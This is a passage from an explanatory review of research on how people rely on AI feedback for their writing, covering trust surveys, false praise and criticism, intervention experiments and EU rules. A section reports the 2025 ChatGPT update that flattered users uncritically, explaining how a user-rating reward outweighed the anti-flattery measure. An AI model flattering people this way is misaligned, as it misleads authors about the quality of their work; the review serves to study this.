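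In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments*, biology students who had made infographics rated feedback from AI and from other students about equally on most measures, but they trusted their peers' feedback more and used it more often. The comparison covered only 34 assignments.

Researchers have also rated AI feedback on their own papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that they found it helpful, that it overlapped significantly with human reviewers' comments, and that it sometimes raised points the reviewers had not. An author's rating of how helpful the feedback was cannot show whether such a point is a real weakness that every reviewer missed or a mistake by the model.

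### Why people use feedback they distrust

The Australian students' comments suggest why they used feedback that many of them did not trust. They could ask a chatbot for feedback repeatedly without feeling like a burden, and some felt safer showing it weak work or asking questions they would be embarrassed to ask a teacher. A student who considers her lecturer far more reliable may still ask a chatbot the night before a deadline, when she would otherwise get no feedback.

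A writer's general distrust of a chatbot also does little to help her judge any particular comment. If she can't tell the good comments from the bad, following all of them may still be her best policy, as in the earlier example of Ana. She could truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust the chatbot and then accept everything it suggests.

Some of the 30-point gap in trust may also reflect the teacher's role in marking, rather than a belief that chatbots judge writing badly. A student's teacher often marks the final essay, so the teacher's comments are a good guide to the mark even when another expert would disagree with them, while a chatbot's comments have no such connection to the mark.

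### How often students reject comments in class

Wei Wei of Macao Polytechnic University and colleagues in Hong Kong and Macao studied 45 computer science undergraduates who used ChatGPT's feedback to revise argumentative essays in their second language. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing*, the students rejected 45.9% of the feedback, including 58.7% of comments on content, such as the structure of the argument, and 41.3% of comments on form, such as grammar.

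Those two figures add up to 100%, so they may instead show how the rejected comments divided between content and form. In that case, students might have rejected more comments on content only because ChatGPT made more of them. The researchers' explanation, that advice on content is more subjective, would still be plausible, but the figures would be weaker evidence for it.

The team compared students' written reflections with the changes they made and found four main reasons for rejecting feedback. Some comments were unclear or misread what the student meant, some asked for too much work, and some contradicted advice from teachers and classmates. Students also found the feedback impersonal and short on emotional support. A comment can be right despite any of these problems, so some rejections may have been under-reliance, for example if a student skipped a sound suggestion because it meant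 rewriting three paragraphs.

### False praise and false criticism

In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues examined what pupils did when automated feedback was wrong. Pupils aged about 13 or 14 at American schools wrote essays on the physics of a roller coaster. PyrEval, an older language-processing system rather than a chatbot, checked each essay for six important ideas. It showed a green tick for each idea it detected and an orange question mark for each one it didn't. The pupils then revised their essays.

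The researchers read the essays of 60 pupils to check which ideas each one actually contained. A tick beside a missing idea counted as false praise, and a question mark beside an idea the pupil had included counted as false criticism. The published totals are below.

| PyrEval's feedback | Times given | Times wrong | Pupils revised that idea when the feedback was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick (idea present) | 255 | 67 (26%) | 15 of 67 (22%) |
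| Question mark (idea missing) | 105 | 24 (23%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Ticks and question marks were wrong about equally often, so pupils had no better reason to believe one than the other. They acted on nearly all the false criticism and accepted most of the false praise. Acting on false criticism is a commission error, though sometimes a mild one, since the pupil may only restate a correct idea. Accepting false praise is an omission error that leaves a gap in the essay.

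Pupils acted on about 72% of the justified criticism, compared with 92% of the false criticism. The number of errors is small, but the pattern makes sense if pupils find it easier to expand on an idea they already understand than to add one they have missed. High uptake of criticism is therefore poor evidence that people can recognise good criticism.

The errors occurred even though the pupils knew that the feedback might not be fully accurate and the chart included PyrEval's estimate of its own accuracy for each idea. The study had no group without feedback, so it cannot show that the ticks caused pupils to leave the gaps. A pupil who did not know that an idea belonged in the essay might have left it out anyway. Pupils who corrected less of the false praise scored slightly lower on a later physics test, but that analysis included only 34 pupils, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

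### Confidence under three feedback workflows

*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of offering AI feedback to 13,037 students in 70 course offerings. The students wrote learning resources for their classmates, such as multiple-choice questions and worked examples. In the first, they could request a fixed set of comments on a draft. In the second, they received comments only if they opened a chat and asked for help. The third gave them comments, prompted them to select the suggestions they considered relevant, and let them discuss those suggestions with the AI.

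The researchers did not assign students to the workflows at random. Each workflow ran in a different semester, and the language model changed before the last one.

| | Fixed comments | Optional chat | Comments with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semester | First, 2025 | Second, 2025 | First, 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Resources edited after AI help | 18.8% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
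| Students' confidence in their self-assessment (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Classmates' rating of the work (0 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

The estimates in the last two rows account for the same student having written several resources. The largest difference in confidence was 0.17 of a point. With so many students, this is unlikely to be chance, but different courses, a better model or greater familiarity with AI could explain it just as well as the workflow could. The editing rates are not strictly comparable either, because the researchers counted only edits made immediately after the feedback for fixed comments, but any later edit for the third workflow.

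Students who could request fixed comments were slightly more confident than students who had the optional chat, which almost nobody used, but their work got slightly lower ratings from classmates. Feedback may have made students surer of their work without improving it, but the evidence for this is weak because students gave confidence ratings for 97% of resources in the first semester and only 31% in the second. Alsaiari and colleagues also did not test whether confident students assessed their own work more accurately, so it is unclear whether any of the confidence was misplaced.

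Students opened the optional chat for only 1% of drafts, although nearly half of the Australian students in the earlier survey said they used AI for feedback. People who take a draft to a chatbot have already decided they want an opinion, whereas the students on this platform were completing a routine task with a chat icon beside it. Some may also have used ChatGPT in another window, which the platform could not record.

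### What real conversations record

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to chatbots outside the classroom. They used two large collections of real conversations, one that people had shared publicly and one that people had agreed to contribute to research. From 98,007 conversations they took 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

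A language model classified each of these responses as checking the answer (asking "Are you sure?" or wanting a source), challenging it (disputing it or offering a correction), or accepting it (simply carrying on). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on after the other 71.3%.

Users seem to have questioned writing help less than most other help. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five relevant exchanges and selected the 10% in which users questioned the largest share of answers, about 71% or more. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a technical problem and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason is that faulty code often fails when run, while a weak paragraph produces no error message. But the writing conversations included requests to draft or edit text as well as to judge it, so 5.2% is only a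 rough guide to how authors respond to assessments of their work.

The study also tested whether the wording of an answer went with the user's response. It used a relative risk ratio, which for checking is

RRR = (checks ÷ acceptances, with the wording) / (checks ÷ acceptances, without it).

Users were more likely to check an answer when it expressed uncertainty (ratio 1.10). If they check 20 answers for every 100 they accept, this ratio means they check 22 for every 100 when the answer expresses uncertainty. The ratio for challenging such answers was 1.04. Confident wording had no detectable relation to checking, but users were slightly more likely to challenge answers that used it (1.08). All eleven features of the answers together, including links and disclaimers, predicted the user's response only a little better than chance (AUC 0.55).

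These associations are far smaller than the effects of wording in the trivia game, where people relied on confident answers about six times as often as on doubtful ones. The game hid the answers, so players had only the wording to judge by. Chatbots may also use firm language more often when a user is already arguing with them, which would hide any tendency of firm language to reduce arguing. The conversation records therefore do not refute the experiments, but they also do not support the idea that tone has a large effect on whether people visibly question an answer.

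### What the records leave out

Conversation records cannot show what a user believed or did next. Suppose a chatbot tells three applicants that their proposals are strong, and each replies, "Thanks, now shorten the abstract." The first believes the chatbot and submits her proposal. The second sends his to a colleague, who finds a gap in the budget. The third had already decided to submit hers whatever the chatbot said. Because their conversations look the same, all three would count as accepting the feedback.

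Each pair needs a reply from the user, so an applicant who reads the verdict and closes the window would not be counted. This omission matters more for assessments than for most other uses of chatbots, because a favourable verdict is a natural place to stop.

Questioning an answer is sometimes poor judgement. A writer who disputes a correct criticism of her essay counts as challenging the chatbot, and the chatbot may withdraw the criticism in response. Biswas and Lin measured how often people questioned answers, but they did not assess which answers were right, so their figures don't show how often people should have questioned them.

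Mouse and keyboard records add some detail about what people do between messages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people use a chatbot to rank items by survival value, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot was instructed to make plausible mistakes. The researchers measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these mistakes ended up in people's work, then looked for patterns of activity that went with high or low scores.

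In the trip-planning task, the people who over-relied most usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who over-relied least did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In two of the tasks, people with low over-reliance tended to read the instructions carefully before using the chatbot. A small group in the ranking task paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but then adopted its wrong answer. Under Biswas and Lin's method, such questions would count as scrutiny, even though they did not prevent over-reliance in this group.

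This was a laboratory study, and the patterns may not carry over to other tasks. Most of the useful signs involved text that people could copy. They might help detect an author who pastes in suggested paragraphs unread, but not one who accepts a verdict of "ready to submit", because that involves no copying.

KQED's *'Metacognitive Laziness'* describes an experiment that used such records and randomly assigned 117 Chinese students to revise an English essay with ChatGPT, a human writing coach, a checklist or no help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most but spent less time evaluating them and did not learn more about the topic. The essays alone would not have shown this difference in how the students worked. KQED also reports that Anthropic analysed 574,740 conversations between students and Claude and found that almost half were requests for direct answers with little further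 discussion. The analysis does not show whether students checked those answers afterwards.

### How a ChatGPT update became too flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too agreeable. OpenAI described the events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

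VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to offer "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea", which would include a poor business plan or a weak proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During training, the company scores a model's replies on several weighted measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

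To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest assessment of an essay gets 8 points on the main score and 4 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9.

| Invented weights | Honest assessment | Flattering assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main score 90%, users' ratings 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Main score 60%, users' ratings 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Neither assessment has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

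OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat such problems as grounds for delaying a release. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

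The episode, which involved a product in everyday use, supports the experimental finding that people like agreeable chatbots, but it doesn't show how many people acted on the praise. The public complaints show that users can notice flattery when it is extreme or appears suddenly. Slightly inflated ratings on every essay would be much harder to notice.

### Why acceptance rates differ so widely

The students in Hong Kong and Macao accepted about 54% of ChatGPT's feedback, while the American students in Tao and colleagues' experiment who gave no reasons for their decisions accepted 65% of deliberately flawed suggestions. Poor feedback would normally lower acceptance, so feedback quality alone cannot explain this difference unless the feedback in Hong Kong and Macao was even worse than the flawed suggestions. The quality of ordinary ChatGPT comments does vary with the model, the prompt and the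 essay.

The tasks probably explain more. Tao and colleagues' students were working on an ungraded proposal, and many decided quickly. The students in Hong Kong and Macao had to make the changes in their own essays, in a second language, and gave workload as one reason for rejecting advice. They could also compare ChatGPT's advice with advice from teachers and classmates. Students in the workflow study edited their work even less often after feedback, but that figure counts whole resources rather than individual suggestions, so it is not directly comparable.

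The studies also differ in whether they recorded which suggestions were right. Tao and colleagues did, so they could count both the wrong suggestions that were accepted and the right ones that were rejected. Without such a record, a rejection rate of 45.9% could come from students who rejected only bad advice or from students who ignored good and bad advice alike, so it is not evidence that students in ordinary classes avoid over-reliance.

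Rejection rates also leave out praise, because an author has nothing to reject when a chatbot tells her a section is fine. In Dey and colleagues' study, pupils left 52 gaps in their essays after the system had wrongly marked the missing ideas as present. Counting only how often pupils followed or rejected criticism would have missed these gaps.

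## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance should lead people to accept fewer wrong assessments while still accepting right ones. A fall in trust or in overall reliance doesn't show that people are doing either. For example, an author who ignores chatbots altogether relies on them less, but she would miss a correct warning about a gap in her proposal's budget. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) gives a fall in reliance as the main result in its title.

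### Teaching people about AI's limits

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether a short lesson reduces over-reliance. Their 36 participants were in the final year of school in Estonia. Nineteen read a text that explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles. For each puzzle they saw ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong in four cases, and decided whether to use it.

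| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The text's apparent effect on wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but its effect on right answers was statistically significant. The text made students more doubtful without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last row, which follows from the other two, suggests that they made slightly worse choices overall.

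The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a real reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had read the text in under 30 seconds, which probably made the text look more effective than it would be in a classroom. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but taking longer was not a simple solution because students who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of those.

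Students who read the text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not detectably better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments in which other texts did reduce over-reliance. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, the text was a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text also reduced under-reliance. A warning may help more if it tells people when to expect mistakes. For example, it could tell students that models tend to mark weak essays too high, rather than only that models make errors.

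In a larger experiment on warnings about risk, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026) asked 500 American adults about using chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards that each described a risk with an example conversation, and wrote brief reflections on them. Some of these groups read about risks specific to health, and some also learned why language models produce such errors.

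The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Describing health-specific risks lowered trust more than describing general ones, while explaining the causes made no significant difference. People's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot hardly changed, at 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them.

Participants never had to decide whether to accept correct or incorrect advice, so the experiment can't show whether the loss of trust improved anyone's decisions. Higher confidence about when to rely on language models would not have shown this either, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood the models less well were more confident. The procedure may also have caused some of the fall in trust, since people who have just written about the dangers of chatbots can guess what the researchers expect them to say.

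The effect depended on what people wanted from a chatbot. After reading the cards, they were less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship. A writer who mainly wants encouragement might likewise keep using a chatbot no matter how much she learns about its mistakes.

### Making people think before they accept

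Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can act on its output. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, for example, requiring written reasons reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

Much of the interest in this approach comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to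 remove, and it combines the three forcing designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first recovered nearly half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong, but it made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy. This seems to be because it also made them reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the published averages imply that when it was right, people who saw its suggestions immediately answered about 72% of questions correctly, compared with about 67% for those who had to think first. On these rough figures, forcing would do more harm than good with an AI that was right more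 than about 79% of the time.

The benefit was also less clear when the whole decision was counted, including the replacement. People followed wrong advice on 30% of the relevant questions without forcing and on 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex to use than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but they did not find the task itself harder. Those with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the people who enjoyed such thinking least were the most likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, so forcing designs may be least helpful to the people most prone to over-reliance.

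Deciding first requires no special software. Before opening the chat, an author can write down what mark she thinks her essay deserves and where it is weakest. A teacher can mark an essay before looking at the AI's mark, which would keep that mark from anchoring her own. Either person may still respond badly when the two judgements differ, and the meal experiment shows that she may wrongly prefer her own.

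The kind of question people have to answer also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth got no questions. Everyone then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use.

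Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions seemed to bring no benefit and may have done harm. But people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users might choose the less effective one.

These participants judged whether a draft was ready, which is close to what an author wants a chatbot to do, although the draft was the AI's and not their own. A grant applicant could similarly ask what the chatbot has assumed about the funder. If it praised her proposal for originality but the scheme mainly rewards feasibility, she learns little about her chances from the praise.

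Researchers sometimes recommend prompts like these without having tested them. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students who used a chatbot for programming, recommends reflection prompts, required justifications and feedback on how often students accept AI suggestions. Its evidence is a modest correlation (r = 0.355) between how much students over-relied and how much they thought they had, which suggests they were partly aware of the problem. A weakness of feedback on acceptance rates is that Ana and Ben in the earlier example would get the same message.

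### Showing where the model is unsure

If a chatbot marked the doubtful parts of its assessment, a writer could concentrate on checking those. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a chatbot's uncertainty. The 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw the uncertain words shaded in red.

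The shading came from the probabilities the model assigns as it generates text. Models produce words in one or more pieces, and the display gave each word an uncertainty of

u = 1 − exp((log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k),

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of its k pieces. A one-piece word with a probability of 0.9 gets an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right |
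|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People accepted both right and wrong answers about six percentage points more often, so the marking did not help them tell the two apart. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly.

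People who saw the diagram opened links about 43% less often and searched the web about 28% less often than those who were shown no uncertainty information. They were no more likely to agree with the AI, and they were less confident in their own answers. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

The results may have been poor partly because the model's uncertainty did not predict its errors well. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the estimates that current methods produce, which are often too confident when the answer is wrong. In an assessment, shading based on word probabilities can also reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the work. In "Your proposal is strong", for example, the model might give "strong" a low probability only because "good" or "convincing" would have fitted equally well.

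People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. An author who reads "85% confident" under a verdict on her essay could make the same mistakes.

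Warren and colleagues then tested several displays of confidence and sources on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The displays had small effects on how people saw the AI, and these disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. Writers seldom learn whether the feedback they get is right, so a misleading first impression of the AI could last much longer for them.

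### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could help people find the flaw in a wrong answer, or it could make the answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a follow-up to their work on hedged wording. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions. Before answering each one, they read a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and responses came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

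| Added to the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw only the answer.

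The last column matters for authors because a chatbot will usually answer follow-up questions. About two thirds of people wanted to ask something else after a wrong answer with no explanation, compared with just over a quarter when the wrong answer came with an explanation. An author who gets plausible reasons for a favourable verdict may be satisfied and not ask the question that would have exposed the verdict's weakness.

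Sources helped even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. In written comments, 45 people said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. But 29 said they had rejected one because it had no sources, which can lead people to reject correct answers. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, while links from ordinary chatbots are sometimes fake or irrelevant.

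An assessment of an essay rarely has sources in this sense, and no link can establish that an argument is original. But a chatbot could support parts of its assessment by quoting the sentence it calls unclear, or the line in the funder's rules that a proposal's budget breaks, and the author could check both.

Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put the contradictions there deliberately, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves.

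A writer can look for the same kind of contradiction in feedback, such as praise for a clear structure followed by a complaint that the reader will get lost. Finding none is only weak evidence that the feedback is right, because a model's comments usually match its score even when the score is wrong.

### Feedback tied to a rubric

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a feedback system around a rubric, a table that lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes several levels of performance on each. The system scores the essay on each criterion, and the writer can click on any level to see why the essay did or didn't reach it. The writer can also ask for specific changes that would raise the essay to a higher level, then accept or reject each one.

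The researchers asked 48 students to revise short argumentative essays that other people had written. A third used iRULER, a third got an ordinary overall score with general comments, and a third got scores on the same rubric without iRULER's explanations or built-in suggestions. The last two groups could ask a chatbot for changes. A language model scored the essays out of 100 before and after revision, first without the rubric and then with it.

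| | General comments | Rubric scores only | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, scored without the rubric | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Average gain, scored with the rubric | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| How correct the feedback seemed (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Essays improved more with iRULER than with general comments under both scoring methods. iRULER's advantage over plain rubric scores was significant only when the model scored the essays without the rubric. Students also revised two essays without AI, one before using their system and one after. Those who had used iRULER improved the most from the first to the second, so they may have learned something rather than just accepted good edits.

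The scoring favours the system somewhat, because students who follow a model's suggestions are likely to write in a way that a model scores highly. Two experienced writing tutors scored half of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the model's (a kappa of 0.88 with the rubric). This makes the gains more credible, though the tutors used the same rubric.

None of this measures over-reliance. Bai and colleagues did not plant any wrong feedback, so nobody knows whether students would have noticed it. Students considered iRULER's feedback more correct, which could be a warning sign, since its explanations might make wrong scores more persuasive, as explanations did with Theta's answers. Corsi and colleagues found that giving models the university's rubric did not make their marks more accurate. But a rubric does give the author something specific to check, such as whether the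 essay really lacks a counterargument. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by lowering or raising some of the scores and seeing which ones students challenge.

### Changing the request or the model

Common advice for authors who use chatbots is to ask for criticism, hide that the work is theirs, or have it compared with other work. Researchers have tested parts of this advice, but they have mostly measured the chatbots' replies rather than what authors then believe or do.

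In Naveed and Fain's tests, telling a model to put accuracy first reduced its flattery but did not remove it. People who revised their emails with the accuracy-first model did not write detectably better emails.

Asking a model only for criticism can help an author avoid false praise, but it can also produce false criticism. A model asked for the five worst problems in a proposal will probably list five, even if the proposal has fewer. The pupils in Dey and colleagues' study acted on nearly all the false criticism they received, so an author who asks only for criticism may end up damaging sound work. She can limit this risk by asking for evidence from the text for each problem and checking it before she revises.

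Leaving out any claim of authorship is easier to justify, since it takes no effort and avoids the warmer comments that such a claim tends to bring. Saying that someone else wrote the text had little more effect than saying nothing, so writers don't need to lie about who wrote it.

The best evidence on how well models judge one person's work against another's comes from Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays. Marked examples and guidance corrected the models' average marks but not their ranking of the essays. Examples may therefore correct marks that are generally too generous without showing an author whether her essay is better than her classmate's.

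In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, sixteen people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then returned to the same questions with follow-up prompts such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer". Because everyone had already attempted the questions, this design could not separate the effect of the prompts from that of a second try.

If developers trained models differently, authors would not have to find the right prompt themselves. Vennemeyer and colleagues showed that researchers can change how much a model praises people with little effect on how often it agrees with them, so a developer could in principle reduce the praise directly. A simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people would be better at recognising doubtful answers if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. But neither study gave authors assessments from a model trained in this way.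 A fair trial would have such a model and an ordinary one assess essays of known quality, and count how often authors accepted each model's right and wrong verdicts.

### EU rules on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses include deciding admissions and evaluating learning outcomes in education, and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates in employment. The Act's list does not name the review of grant proposals. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*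 (National Law Review, July 2026). Awareness may not be enough, since the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes still accepted nearly half of its wrong answers.

Little of this applies to an author who asks a general chatbot about her own work. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intended, and the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. The rules would cover a recruiter who screens resumes with a tool built for screening, or a university that uses an AI system to mark essays. If the university adapted a general chatbot for official marking, it could also take on the duties of a provider. Article 14 would not protect a student who asks the same chatbot for feedback on her own essay.
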